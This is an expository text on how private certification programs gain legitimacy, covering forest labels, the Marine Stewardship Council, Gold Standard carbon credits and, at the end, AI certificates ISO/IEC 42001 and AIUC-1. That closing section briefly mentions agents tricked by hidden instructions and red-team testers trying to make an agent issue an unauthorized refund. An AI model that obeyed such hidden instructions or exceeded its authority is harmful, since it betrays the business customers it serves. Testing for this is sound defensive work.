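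This is a serious problem for using certified area to measure legitimacy, because the area could grow fastest where the people affected have the least chance to influence the program. In Indonesia, FSC auditors withheld or suspended certificates where land rights were in dispute. Defenders of the FSC could fairly say that the Indonesian result is therefore to its credit, but it also means that certification did least where the conflicts were worst.

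China also built its own program. The China Forest Certification Council joined PEFC in 2011, and PEFC first endorsed its program in 2014. When that endorsement came up for renewal, the consultancy Indufor compared the program's rules with PEFC's updated benchmarks. In a draft report in August 2021, Indufor found 35 failures to conform in the forest management standard and 60 in the rules for certifying groups of owners. PEFC and the Chinese council paused the assessment while the council rewrote its documents. Indufor's *Conformity Assessment of the Revised China Forest Certification Scheme* (2022) found only eight minor failures and recommended endorsement, on condition that the council fix them.

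The new group rules had no failures because they were largely identical to PEFC's own text. This rapid convergence in wording is poor evidence that foresters or officials had changed their minds about how to manage forests, because it came from copying a document in a few months.

The Chinese council also changed some of what it copied, including references to declarations of the International Labour Organization and to bodies that China does not recognise, such as Transparency International. Indufor noted that the conventions China had signed did not set requirements equal to those in the declarations, although Chinese labour law covered some of the same subjects. A government-authorised agency accredits the auditors who inspect forests.

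An NSMD program is supposed to operate without state authority, and the Chinese program plainly does not. It certifies 3.8 million hectares, a small area for such a large country, but 551 Chinese certificates cover companies that process or trade the wood. PEFC recognition gives exporters a label that foreign buyers know, while the government keeps control at home. Laos's Department of Forestry is preparing a similar program with World Bank support, and PEFC expects an application in 2027.

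### Legality laws and the European regulation

Importing countries also began to regulate the timber trade directly. The United States banned trade in illegally logged wood in 2008 by amending the Lacey Act, an old wildlife law. The European Union's Timber Regulation has applied since 2013. It prohibits illegal timber and requires importers to exercise *due diligence*, which means collecting information about where the wood came from, assessing the risk that it was illegal and reducing that risk.

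These laws require less than the FSC does, since a company can log legally and still manage a forest badly. But they apply to everyone who sells in the market, and an importer can't avoid them by giving up a label. For importers worried about prosecution, a certificate became convenient evidence.

The EU's deforestation regulation replaces the Timber Regulation and covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soy as well as wood, along with products made from them, such as chocolate and furniture. Companies will have to show that their goods were produced legally and on land where nobody cleared forest after 2020, and supply the land's coordinates.

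As of early December 2026, the EU deforestation regulation does not yet apply. After several setbacks, it is due to start on 30 December 2026, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026). The EU amended the regulation in December 2025, and the European Commission followed with a simplification package in May 2026, according to PaperAge's *Cepi Publishes Updated Guidance on the Revised EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026). The list of products the regulation covers may still change. Britain plans its own rules for companies with a turnover above £1 million. Defra expects legislation in 2027 that would at first require only that production complied with local law, according to *The UK's approach to deforestation regulations* (2026).

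The European regulation lets a company use a certificate as supporting information when it assesses risk, but the company must still do its own due diligence and remains liable if the goods break the rules. An importer of FSC-certified plywood, for example, needs the coordinates of the forest just like any other importer.

The certifiers have adapted by selling help with compliance. PEFC has written a standard for due diligence systems, and Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified* (2026) reports that a rubber company received the first such certificate in Cambodia. European energy law gives private certificates more weight, since the Commission recognises a separate PEFC certificate as a way for companies to show that they meet the sustainability rules of the Renewable Energy Directive. Within six months of its launch, 109 companies had obtained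 it.

Governments also affect certification as buyers. In February 2025 PEFC sent a delegation to Malaysia to examine the national program there, and members of the Dutch committee that assesses timber for government purchasing joined as observers. An independent consultant then recommended better procedures for obtaining indigenous communities' consent, clearer maps and better handling of complaints. The Malaysian council built the recommendations into its review. It had good reason to do so, because the Dutch committee can affect the program's access to government contracts.

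Forestry looks most like the hybrid of government and private authority, one of the five futures that Auld, Balboa and their colleagues listed in 2009. That is hard to reconcile with phase III, in which a program governs by its own members' consent, because a firm that buys a certificate to satisfy a customs officer is complying with the government.

### A different reason to obey

Private standard-setters have also changed how they justify themselves. Dingwerth (2017), in *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative*, argues that they now rely less on claims about democratic process, such as open membership, balanced representation and transparency. Newer standard-setters put more emphasis on results, reliable checks and their contribution to goals that governments have agreed on.

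He gives two reasons. The first is that private rule-making became familiar. The first programs were new in the 1990s, and people reasonably asked who had authorised them to write rules for everyone else. The FSC answered with its chambers and its assembly, but later programs no longer needed such an elaborate answer. The second reason is that in 2004 the ISEAL Alliance, an umbrella body for sustainability standards, wrote many of the democratic features into a code of good practice. Few people still doubted that private standards could be legitimate, so its members used the code mainly to set themselves apart from less credible competitors.

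The other reason is what Dingwerth calls the *state prerogative*. Where governments have already agreed on rules or goals, a private body can say it is helping to carry them out, so it has less need to defend its own right to make rules. He points to carbon standards, most of which adapt existing rules and aim to serve the UN climate agreements. Where governments have failed to agree, as happened with forests at Rio, a private body has to find its mandate elsewhere.

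Dingwerth's evidence on the newer programs comes mostly from websites and from the reports that standard-setters file with ISEAL. The FSC wrote at more length about equal rights among its chambers than programs for palm oil, cotton and sugarcane wrote about representation. This difference between old and new programs is clearer than any change over time. Dingwerth found it hard to tell whether the older programs had toned down the democratic argument, and the Marine Stewardship Council still reported on inclusiveness more fully than many newer programs did. The documents also record what programs tell their audiences, which may not be what persuades a sawmill owner.

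The latest annual reports partly fit his argument. PEFC's highlights for 2025 include its alignment with the deforestation regulation and its recognition under the energy directive. The FSC's report still features its assembly and membership prominently, but the FSC is also revising its principles to match global climate and biodiversity goals, and its board has approved a strategy on both subjects through 2032.

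If Dingwerth is right, the three-phase model leaves out a route to acceptance. A program that serves goals set by governments can gain acceptance without building the community of former opponents that phase III requires. Firms may think it right to follow the program's rules, so their support can be moral as well as pragmatic. But that support depends partly on accepting the governments' right to set the goals, and the program could lose it if the governments changed those goals.

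## Fisheries: the Marine Stewardship Council

Governments control fishing more closely than forestry. A landowner can choose to leave trees standing, but a fishing crew usually draws on the same stock as other crews, and a government decides how much they can catch in total. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which runs the leading label for wild-caught fish, has had to win acceptance from governments as well as from fishing companies, buyers and campaigners.

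### A program started by a customer

In the mid-1990s Greenpeace was campaigning against industrial fishing for sandeel, a small North Sea fish that seals and seabirds eat and that factories turn into meal and oil. According to the book chapter *The Marine Stewardship Council*, Greenpeace asked Unilever and other companies to stop selling products made with fish oil. Unilever was then the world's largest buyer of frozen fish. WWF had its own ocean campaign, whose staff had heard about the FSC from colleagues. In 1996 WWF and Unilever announced a similar program for fisheries, the MSC, and founded it the next year. In *The emergence and effectiveness of the Marine Stewardship Council*, Gulbrandsen (2009) says WWF wanted a partner that could get certified fish into supermarkets. Unilever needed an answer to its critics. Campaign pressure therefore helped create the program, although the 2007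 version of the three-phase model places such pressure in phase II.

The founders copied the FSC's name and general idea but not its voting chambers, and a board of trustees runs the organization. The MSC gives governments no special status but doesn't exclude them. Alaska's Department of Fish and Game, for example, applied for a certificate for the state's salmon. The standard is narrower than the FSC's. Its three principles cover the health of the fish stock, the effect on the ecosystem, and the quality of management, which includes obeying the law. The MSC left out fish farming and most social questions, although several commentators wanted the social questions included.

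Unilever's involvement promised demand for the label, but it made people suspicious. Bernstein and Cashore name the company's dominance as one reason few environmental and social groups supported the MSC at first. Critics also feared that small-scale fishers in poorer countries could not afford certification. WWF's Michael Sutton replied that the label could give those fishers an advantage over northern competitors, many of whose fish stocks had collapsed.

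Fishers in several countries distrusted the MSC because a company that helped write the rules would also be buying their fish. Swedish fishers turned the MSC down and developed a standard with KRAV, a Swedish organic label.

### The review of 2001

The founders gave up formal control quickly. An international board took over in March 1998, and the founders' start-up money ended that June. But critics still complained of a "democratic deficit", cumbersome committees and decisions made out of sight. The MSC, which had about a dozen staff, consulted on its governance for ten months and announced a new structure in July 2001.

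The main addition was a stakeholder council, divided into public-interest and commercial groups. Two stakeholder representatives also sat on the board (Tully 2004, *Access to Justice Within the Sustainable Development Self-Governance Model*). A technical board advised on scientific questions. The trustees kept the final say because, according to Gulbrandsen, the MSC wanted to avoid the slowness of the FSC's membership system. Environmental groups, which can put motions to a vote at the FSC, can therefore only give advice at the MSC.

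By 2004 the MSC had the support of 100 companies, environmental groups and consumer groups from 20 countries, according to Tully. That figure doesn't show how many were campaign groups, or how many the review had won over. Outside evaluators later asked the MSC to involve stakeholders more. According to ICSF's *MSC*, the board replied that it was already considering many of the evaluators' proposals.

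Some European governments had a more basic objection, questioning whether a private body had any right to govern fish stocks. Nordic governments pressed the FAO to run a label instead. Developing countries opposed this, fearing that a label would restrict their exports, so the FAO issued voluntary guidelines for fish labels in 2005. The MSC changed its objection procedure to comply and handed the accreditation of auditors to a separate organisation. In October 2025 the FAO gave the MSC an award for its contribution to fisheries management. This illustrates Dingwerth's point that private programs gain acceptance by serving goals that governments have already agreed on.

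### Who joined, and what they had to change

As phase I predicts, the early members were mostly well-run fisheries. Kaiser and Edwards-Jones, whose work Gulbrandsen summarises, found that the first 11 certified fisheries caught few other species by accident, worked in areas where one country controlled access, and had strict, enforced rules. Applicants could also drop out quietly, because the MSC process begins with a confidential pre-assessment. By 2004, fewer than half of the pre-assessed fisheries had continued to a full assessment.

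In 2006 the MSC and a consultancy looked for environmental gains from certification and found only one major ecological improvement connected with it. The toothfish fishery around South Georgia had reduced its accidental catch of endangered seabirds while preparing for its assessment.

Besides cost, overfishing by other fleets kept some fisheries out. If ten fleets fish the same stock of cod and nine take too much, the tenth can't meet the standard however carefully it fishes, because the stock is still shrinking. It needs a government to restrain the other nine. In the model, joining is a firm's own choice, which fits a forest owner better than this fleet.

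At the end of 2008 the MSC had 38 certified fisheries and another 88 under assessment, which together supplied about 7% of wild-caught seafood sales. Alaska pollock made up about 60% of the certified volume, and only three certified fisheries were in developing countries. By 2015–16 certified fisheries caught almost 10% of the world's wild seafood, according to Sustainable Brands' *MSC Continues to Make Waves* (2016).

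MSC's annual report, *Progress and Partnership in Sustainable Seafood* (2026), lists 624 certified fisheries at the end of March 2026, with 18.4% of the world's wild marine catch. Another 39 were suspended, 86 were under assessment and 40 were in a program that prepares fisheries for certification. The total of 789 fisheries was almost 7% higher than a year earlier, but their combined catch fell about 4%, from 16.1 to 15.5 million tonnes. The fall may shrink as more complete catch data arrive.

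Coverage varies widely by species. Fisheries in the program, including those not yet certified, catch 72% of the world's whitefish and 62% of its commercial tuna, but only 14% of small open-water fish such as sardines and anchovies.

Some later members had more to change. British Columbia's trawl fishery for bottom-dwelling fish cut its accidental catch of coral and sponge by almost 90% before it was certified in December 2025, according to the MSC. This supports Cashore's view that the real improvements come from firms that join later.

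The reasons members give are mostly commercial. A Namibian hake processor told the MSC that certification had opened "several new, high-value markets". Demand from Japanese shoppers helped persuade a Chinese anchovy fishery to apply. The president of Normandy's regional fisheries committee instead called the label on its scallops "a symbol of pride" after 30 years of collective work. But he was praising the fishers more than the MSC's right to set their rules.

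### How an objection works

Because campaign groups have no vote at the MSC, their main formal way to challenge a certificate is to object. Tully describes the procedure as it stood in the early 2000s:

1. The certifier publishes a draft assessment and accepts comments for 30 days. After a review by outside experts, it announces its decision.
2. A group that took part earlier can object that the assessors ignored, misread or failed to obtain evidence. A group can also object that the certifier broke the procedure in a way that kept it from taking part properly.
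3. The certifier has 30 days to answer, and the objector can explain why the answer is inadequate.
4. The MSC's board has five days to dismiss the objection as frivolous or appoint a panel.
5. The panel decides by majority, with no deadline and no appeal. The next chance to object comes when the certificate is up for renewal, after five years.

The first big test concerned hoki, New Zealand's largest commercial fish species, which earned about NZ$300 million a year in exports. The applicant was a company whose 40 owners held 99% of the national quota. The certifier, SGS, confirmed that the boats were killing some fur seals and seabirds, and found that nobody had properly studied the boats' effect on the ecosystem. It granted the certificate anyway on 14 March 2001, with ten conditions. Eleven days later the Royal Forest and Bird Protection Society, a New Zealand conservation group, objected.

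At the first follow-up audit, the company had still not met seven of the ten conditions, and SGS gave it three more months. The panel did not rule until December 2002. It found that SGS would have been justified in refusing the certificate in 2001, but that the fishery now deserved it. The panel rejected the society's demands for more neutral observers, separate quotas for two hoki populations and a ban on trawling along the seabed. But it told the company to study the risks to the ecosystem, test devices that keep seals out of nets and map where it trawled.

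### Did the losers accept the ruling?

The company had refused to try the seal devices, saying that they didn't work and would reduce its catch. After the ruling, SGS reported that the company was responding promptly to the panel's recommendations, although seal deaths still needed urgent attention. The company was obeying a decision it disliked, but it was also protecting NZ$300 million of exports, which it expected the label to increase, so a purely self-interested company would probably have done the same. Hoki boats are still in the program, and the fishery was recertified in February 2026.

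The society did not accept the outcome. It announced that the appeal showed the fishery "should never have been certified", and SGS conceded that it should not have certified the company in 2001, but the certificate was not withdrawn. Before the ruling, the society had already stopped attending meetings about the fishery, and Greenpeace and a coalition of New Zealand environmental groups had left the process.

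The MSC's procedure gave the society little reason to accept a ruling it disliked. The society spent several months and about NZ$15,000 in staff time on its objection, and an MSC trustee chaired the panel. The society first heard the decision from Greenpeace, while the company knew early enough to prepare its publicity. The MSC later changed its rules so that outsiders could formally raise concerns before a certifier made its final decision.

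Other disputes followed. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010) reports that scores of scientists, Greenpeace and some national branches of WWF, which had co-founded the program, protested MSC procedures or certifications. It calls for stricter standards, less generous interpretation of the rules and an end to a possible financial incentive to certify large fisheries.

Some evidence supported the complaint about interpretation. Fisheries hire their own certifiers, who compete for the work. Trevor Ward compared scores for the first 22 certified fisheries and found that one of the two main certifiers consistently gave higher marks on ecosystem effects than the other. The MSC introduced a new assessment method in 2008 to make scoring more consistent.

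These critics wanted to reform the MSC, so they disputed its rules more than its right to exist. But they made their case in public, whereas phase III would require them to leave the matter to the MSC's own procedures.

### The standard since 2022

In 2022 the MSC launched version 3 of its standard, with stronger rules on lost fishing gear and shark finning (cutting off the fins and discarding the body). Fisheries and assessors soon said parts of it were unworkable. In early 2024 the MSC let new applicants use the previous version, 2.01, until 2026 and gave certified fisheries until 2030 to switch. Its chief executive, Rupert Howes, admitted in ECO Magazine's *MSC Moves Ahead with Plan for Updated Version of Fisheries Standard* that version 3 had "proven problematic". A coalition of more than 90 conservation groups, experts and academics called the delay incredibly disappointing, according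 to SeaChoice's *New MSC standard delayed*.

The MSC now plans to publish version 4 in September 2027. A public consultation on the proposals closes on 8 December 2026. The changes to the rules on endangered, threatened and protected species, which MSC's *Fisheries Program Revisions* sets out, go in both directions:

| Subject | Version 3 | Proposal for version 4 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of protected species | The species can recover to at least half its natural level within three generations or 100 years, whichever is shorter | The fishery's direct impacts do not hinder recovery | Looser |
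| Deaths that nobody observes | Assessors must estimate the number | Assessors must consider them, under a more workable method | Probably looser |
| Very small accidental catches | Assessors may treat them as negligible | Assessors must examine every species in the catch | Stricter |
| Plans to protect these species | A partial strategy is enough for a "best practice" score | The same score requires a full strategy | Stricter |

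Suppose fishing has reduced an albatross population from 100,000 birds to 20,000. Under version 3, a fishery that catches some of these birds has to show that the population can return to 50,000 in time. Under the proposal, it would have to show only that its own boats aren't hindering the recovery, which is much easier if other fleets or introduced rats do most of the damage. The MSC says it dropped the threshold because it excluded many well-managed fisheries and because managers rarely collect the data needed to apply it.

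The proposals loosen a requirement in version 3 that kept many fisheries out and tighten several others. Version 4 should be stricter overall than version 2.01, which many fisheries can still use, since the MSC isn't proposing to abandon the tougher rules on shark finning. But the improvement will come late, because a certified fishery has to meet version 4 only at its first reassessment after its current certificate expires, if that is after 1 March 2030. If the hoki certificate runs for the usual five years, the hoki fishery will have to meet version 4 in 2031, nine years after the launch of version 3.

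This is the phase II dilemma, in which fisheries ask for workable rules and campaigners ask for strict ones. The MSC also gets 93% of its £36.9 million income from licensing its logo, so rules that push out large fisheries would reduce that income.

*MSC seeks feedback on fisheries standards* (Strong, 2026) reports that environmental groups helped fishery representatives and assessors draft the proposals, so some of these groups still think the MSC is worth persuading. Others want an independent review. In *Why the Marine Stewardship Council needs an independent review*, Hammond and Roberts object to the MSC certifying dredgers, trawlers and fisheries where shark finning takes place, although they accept that its label may be more reliable than its rivals'.

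### One dominant label

No fisheries program has played the part that SFI and PEFC played in forestry. The American fishing industry published its own principles in 1997 as an alternative to the MSC, but these were mainly a guide to good practice. KRAV's label stayed Swedish. The FAO guidelines also made it harder to launch a weaker competitor, because they called for independent assessment and scientific evidence.

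Auld's *How Private Programs Have Developed to Certify Social and Environmental Standards* counts six certification programs in fisheries and two in forestry. He argues that programs with a narrow initial focus leave room for others. The MSC left such room by excluding fish farming, but the farming labels that followed cover different fish and don't offer trawler owners an easier certificate.

Phase II therefore took a different course than it had in forestry. An American timber company that disliked the FSC could join SFI and still sell certified wood, but fishing companies have no comparable alternative to the MSC. A company that left would lose customers such as the British supermarket chain Iceland, which buys all its own-brand wild seafood from MSC-certified fisheries. Companies have more reason to press the MSC to change its rules. As a result, much of the argument about strictness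 has been over successive versions of one standard.

It also means that a fishery's loyalty to the MSC is weak evidence of moral support, because it has rarely had a good alternative. The choice between versions of the standard is a better test. World Fishing's *MSC delays new standards roll-out* reported that some fisheries were already moving to version 3 when the MSC allowed them to keep using 2.01. These fisheries were accepting stricter rules than the label required. They may have thought the new rules were right, or they may have already paid to prepare and not wanted to repeat the work.

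## Carbon credits: the Gold Standard, a program attached to a treaty

The FSC's founders turned to a label because governments had failed to agree on a forest treaty. Carbon credits already had a treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, under which developed countries accepted limits on their emissions. The *Clean Development Mechanism* (CDM) let them meet part of those limits by paying for cuts in developing countries, which had no limits. A company that built a hydropower station in China, for example, could show that it replaced electricity from fossil fuels and earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. It could sell the credits in Europe or Japan. A UN board oversaw the system and accredited its auditors. By November 2025 the CDM had registered 7,830 projects and issued more than 2.4 billion credits, according to the UNFCCC, the UN's climate body.

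The Protocol also required the CDM to help host countries develop sustainably. WWF started the Gold Standard, a private label for carbon credits, because it thought many CDM projects did little for people living nearby and some did nothing for the climate.

### What was wrong with the treaty's credits

A credit lets its buyer emit an extra tonne, so total emissions rise unless the project needed the money from credits to go ahead. This condition is called *additionality*. If a wind farm that investors would have built anyway sells 1,000 credits to a German power company, the company emits 1,000 more tonnes and nobody else emits any less. WWF's *The Gold Standard*, the program's founding document from July 2003, criticized several of the first 40 or so proposed projects for failing to show additionality.

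The cheapest emissions cuts also tended to bring the least local benefit. Factories that make a common refrigerant produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. A comparison of offset standards by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI 2008) put the cost of equipping 17 factories to destroy the gas at €100 million, and the value of the credits they would earn by 2012 at €4.7 billion. A company might build a factory just to earn credits for destroying its waste gas, so the CDM stopped new plants from earning them. HFC projects still supplied 34% of the credits sold in 2006, while renewable energy supplied 4%.

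Levin and colleagues note that nobody had defined "sustainable development" for the CDM. Critics said that comment periods were too short, and that people living near a project often had no internet access or could not read its documents. In 2006, China supplied 61% of the credits and all of Africa supplied 3%.

### Extra requirements for the same projects

WWF and its partners sent a draft of their standard to more than 700 people and organisations, received about 50 comments, and published the first version in 2003. The table compares its main requirements with the CDM's, using the WWF document, SEI's comparison and an early brochure from the Gold Standard.

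| Subject | CDM | Gold Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Project types | Nearly all, but not nuclear power, new refrigerant plants or forest protection | Only renewable energy and energy saving by users, with hydropower limited to 15 megawatts |
| Additionality | Developers could choose whether to use the UN's step-by-step test | Developers had to use the UN's test |
| Local benefit | No agreed definition | Net benefit to the environment, society and the economy, with no major harm |
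| Consultation | A comment period | At least two rounds, summaries in the local language, and no significant opposition at the end |

The Gold Standard also told developers to estimate cautiously what emissions would have been without the project. Suppose a small hydropower plant generates 50,000 megawatt-hours a year, and the power it replaces might have emitted either 0.8 or 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The developer would have had to use 0.8, which gives 40,000 credits instead of 45,000.

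All of this fitted into the CDM's procedure. A developer filled in the Gold Standard's version of the UN project form, and the auditor it had already hired for the CDM checked the extra requirements too. The UN still had to approve the project, and the credit came from the UN. The program was still non-state and market-driven, since no government required the label and buyers decided whether to ask for it.

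In 2006 the program added a version for projects outside the CDM, according to the Carbon Offset Guide. These projects served buyers with no legal duty to cut emissions, such as an airline that wanted to offer offsets to its passengers. The projects also had to use the UN's additionality test, so the voluntary version used the treaty's methods without its legal force.

### The case for a symbiotic program

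Levin and colleagues call a program *symbiotic* if it deals with a harmful side effect of an agreement between governments and leaves the agreement in place. Reopening the Kyoto negotiations would have taken years, and countries might have withdrawn concessions. A private label could add the missing safeguards without another vote.

They argue that such a program needs a different kind of legitimacy from the FSC's. The FSC had to explain why a private body should make rules for forests. Anyone who used the CDM had already accepted carbon trading and the UN's part in it, so the Gold Standard only had to persuade them that its extra requirements made sense. Research on policy disputes suggests that opponents agree more easily on methods than on whether to use markets. A symbiotic program also poses no threat to governments, because it gains when people respect the treaty more.

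Levin and colleagues expected the connection to the treaty to bring two further advantages. It would discourage rival labels, so the Gold Standard would be spared the pressure other programs face in phase II to weaken their requirements. It would also make companies less willing to quit, because they would be leaving a larger system.

The label still had to offer its supporters something. Environment Canada bought Gold Standard credits to offset part of the emissions from a UN climate conference in 2005. Its reasons included meeting the expectations of campaign groups, reducing its own risk, and supporting projects with environmental and social benefits. The last reason might be moral, but all three are reasons to favor the credits and don't show that the department thought the Gold Standard had a right to make rules.

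In 2009 Levin and colleagues placed the program in phase I, when it had just over 200 approved projects and a small market of "green" events, companies and governments that wanted to set an example. They didn't consider this a failure, because a program that takes its basic authority from a treaty doesn't need to win over the whole sector. It could keep a stable role beside the CDM even if most developers ignored it. They also imagined a larger success, in which developed countries bought only Gold Standard credits to meet their Kyoto targets.

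They acknowledged that a label for the best projects may make the others look worse, which could reduce support for the treaty's ordinary credits. They also acknowledged that if governments abolished the CDM, the Gold Standard's status would be "ambiguous at best".

### The treaty market fails

The second problem soon became practical. CDM credits sold for as much as €25 a tonne in 2008 but only €0.50 in 2012. CEPR's *Collapse of the Clean Development Mechanism scheme under the Kyoto Protocol*, written by a member of the CDM's board, attributes the fall to the main buyers. The European Union stopped accepting most of the credits in its emissions market, and Japan declined to take on a new Kyoto target. The World Bank left its usual yearly analysis of the international market out of *Mapping Carbon Pricing Initiatives 2013* because conditions had made the exercise pointless.

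The Gold Standard grew to 1,100 projects in more than 70 countries by 2015 (ANSI, *About Gold Standard*, 2015) and to 4,464 projects by the end of 2025 (Gold Standard, *Annual Report 2025*). The later total may include projects at an earlier stage than those counted in 2009, but the program did not shrink with the CDM.

One reason is that the Gold Standard had never relied much on the buyers who disappeared. Levin and colleagues mention that only voluntary buyers bought its credits in 2009. The program had borrowed mostly credibility and technical rules from the treaty, and these survived the fall in prices.

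Judging by prices, voluntary buyers seem to have wanted more than the UN's approval. Around 2020, CDM credits cost only €1 to €2. In early 2022, credits from clean-cooking projects, which replace smoky fires with better stoves, sold for about $12, according to the Clean Cooking Alliance's *Industry Snapshot* (2026). The comparison is rough because other programs also issue cooking credits and the projects differ in kind, but buyers with no legal duty could have chosen the cheaper UN credits. Most of these buyers want to look like leaders or satisfy critics, so their support is pragmatic and can fade. The price of cooking credits has since halved to about $6, and in 2025 clean-cooking projects added 26.6 million credits to a growing unsold surplus.

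Governments have now closed the CDM, long after the Gold Standard stopped depending on it. Developers had until 30 June 2026 to request their last credits, and most of the remaining operations end on 31 December 2026.

### Rivals came anyway

The expected barrier to rivals did not hold in the wider market. In *Blurred Lines*, Green (2016) counted 39 private offset standards in 2014. SEI had already compared several of them in 2008, a year before Levin and colleagues made their prediction. The most important was the Verified Carbon Standard, which business groups including the International Emissions Trading Association founded. It accepted nearly every type of project, and by 2014 more of the other private standards recognised it than recognised the Gold Standard.

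The reason seems to be that any program could draw on the treaty's credibility. The Verified Carbon Standard accepts any method developed under the CDM, and Green found that almost all the leading private standards build on the CDM in some way. Once buyers were purchasing credits voluntarily, the Gold Standard was competing with programs that could cite the same UN methods and require less. Levin and colleagues may still have been right that nobody would bother to launch a second label for CDM projects alone.

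The Gold Standard has widened its own rules. It at first rejected carbon sequestration projects, which store carbon in trees or soil, explaining in an early brochure that they don't change "our fundamental relationship to fossil fuel consumption". In 2024 it reported notable growth in forestry and registered its first project to remove carbon dioxide by engineering. This looks like the conforming that Cashore and his co-authors saw in forest certification, where programs changed to suit the firms they wanted to attract. It could also reflect a changed view of the science, since accepting more kinds of project need not mean checking them less carefully.

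Governments gave the private standards only limited recognition. Of the 41 countries Green studied whose climate policies could include offsets, 12 used private standards in some way, mostly in voluntary schemes. Only Canada, Switzerland and the United States let credits certified under them count towards legal obligations, and of these only Switzerland listed the Gold Standard. Countries with more campaign groups were more likely to use private standards. This suggests that governments responded to outside pressure more than to any lack of expertise, although the sample is small.

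### Attaching to the next treaty

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country, including the developing countries that sell credits, sets its own climate target. The same tonne could therefore count twice, once for the host country, where the cut happened, and once for the buyer. To prevent this, the host country makes a *corresponding adjustment*, adding the sold tonnes back to its own emissions account.

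The Gold Standard has tied itself to this system. For emission cuts made in 2026 or later, it will issue credits only under methods aligned with the Paris Agreement, according to Carbon Pulse's *Gold Standard sets 2026 "vintage mandate" for Paris Agreement alignment* (2025). It also supplies credits for CORSIA, the UN aviation body's scheme requiring airlines to offset part of their emissions. Bush (2025) reports that a cookstove program in Malawi received more than 1.5 million credits that airlines can use, after Malawi's government made the corresponding adjustment. In August 2026 the Gold Standard and its main rival, Verra, which runs the Verified Carbon Standard, launched a shared tool to help governments report these adjustments (Verra, 2026).

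This makes commercial sense because demand from buyers with legal obligations almost tripled in a year while voluntary demand barely grew, according to the World Bank's *Global Carbon Pricing Mobilizes Over $100 Billion for Public Budgets* (2025). But the program gives up some independence in return for access. In April 2026 it had to report changes in its own rules to the aviation body, which reviews whether its credits still qualify, including a new rule on how projects measure their social benefits (Gold Standard, 2026). It also plans to apply for approval under the EU's rules on carbon removal, according to Gold Standard's *Standards Workplan 2026*.

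An airline that buys Malawian credits to meet a legal duty is obeying the aviation body, and accepts the Gold Standard only as one of several approved suppliers. The program's second attachment, to the aviation body, therefore brings it customers but little authority of its own.

### Success without a whole sector

In 2025 the Gold Standard issued 81 million credits, about 19% of the 432 million issued by all public and private programs, a World Bank figure reported in *Carbon Pricing Covers 29% of Global Emissions and Hits Record $107 Billion*. Owners retired (used up) 174 million credits across the market, 37 million of them from the Gold Standard, according to Climate Focus' *Carbon Markets 2025*. The program's share, about a fifth of the market, is larger than its niche in 2009 but far below the near-complete membership of phase III. The program aims to grow, and its *Strategy 2025-2030*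 sets a goal of a billion tonnes of emission cuts by 2030.

The Gold Standard's requirements may have spread further than its label. Ecosystem Marketplace's *VCM Demand Outlook in 2026*, which surveyed project developers and brokers in late 2025, found that benefits to communities and wildlife had become essential to buyers. These benefits are roughly what WWF wanted from the CDM in 2003, though other labels offer them too, and the sellers surveyed may overstate how much their customers care about them.

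Phase III is therefore only one way for a program to succeed, and how much a program needs it depends on what governments already do. Where no public rule exists, as with much of the world's forestry in 1993, firms outside the program may face no requirements, so a small program leaves most of the problem unaddressed. But a label can be useful even if only a minority of firms meet its stricter standard, as long as the rest still have to follow a public rule.

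Attaching a certification program to a treaty works only if the treaty's own rule is reasonably sound. Suppose the CDM issues 100 credits, 30 of them for cuts that would have happened anyway, and the Gold Standard certifies ten of the other 70. The buyers of those ten get what they paid for, but the 30 bad credits still let their owners emit 30 extra tonnes. To prevent that, the Gold Standard would have had to win over nearly all the buyers, or governments would have had to reopen the treaty.

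## AI certificates that business buyers ask for: ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

The Gold Standard could borrow its technical rules from a treaty, but no treaty sets comparable rules for AI, so the organisations that write AI certificates have borrowed from business practice. Many companies already ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines how well the supplier protects customer data. No law required these reports, but according to Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, they became close to compulsory because large buyers began to insist on them when choosing suppliers.

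The sellers of two newer certificates hope to repeat this. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1 covers AI agents, programs that take actions such as paying a refund or changing code.

### ISO/IEC 42001: how a company manages AI

A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO published in late 2023. A company has to show that it has a sound system for managing AI, including clear responsibilities and a way to assess risks. Manimbo, who leads AI services at the American audit firm Schellman, writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* (2026) that the standard does not regulate what an AI system produces or prescribe technical methods. A bank whose chatbot sometimes gives bad advice could still qualify if it had a good process for finding and correcting the errors.

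ISO writes the rules but leaves the auditing to other firms, and national accreditation bodies decide which firms are competent to do it. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* reports that the American accreditation body vetted the audit firm Schellman from February to the end of September 2024 and watched it carry out audits. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year.

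In 2025 ISO published a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for auditors. It adds AI expertise to the general rules for certifiers, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025). ICAEW, the institute for accountants in England and Wales, says auditors need technical, ethical and legal skills, and that the standard also covers independence and confidentiality. India's accreditation board has already added the new rules to the checklist it uses to assess certifiers.

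### AIUC-1: how an agent behaves

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", because insurers can make companies take steps to get certified. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements, which AIUC reproduced in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. Most of the requirements concern things that could go wrong for a business customer, such as leaked data, invented answers and attacks that trick an agent with hidden instructions.

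AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. The supplier would show that the agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions have limits and that the system records each tool use. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. The customer gets a report of what the tester found and what the supplier fixed, but must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

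The two programs divide the work differently:

| Task | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | An international committee | AIUC, with outside advice |
| Accredit the auditors | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Audit the firm | Accredited certifiers | Accredited auditors |
| Test the AI system | Not part of the certificate | AIUC |
| Issue the certificate | The certifier | AIUC |
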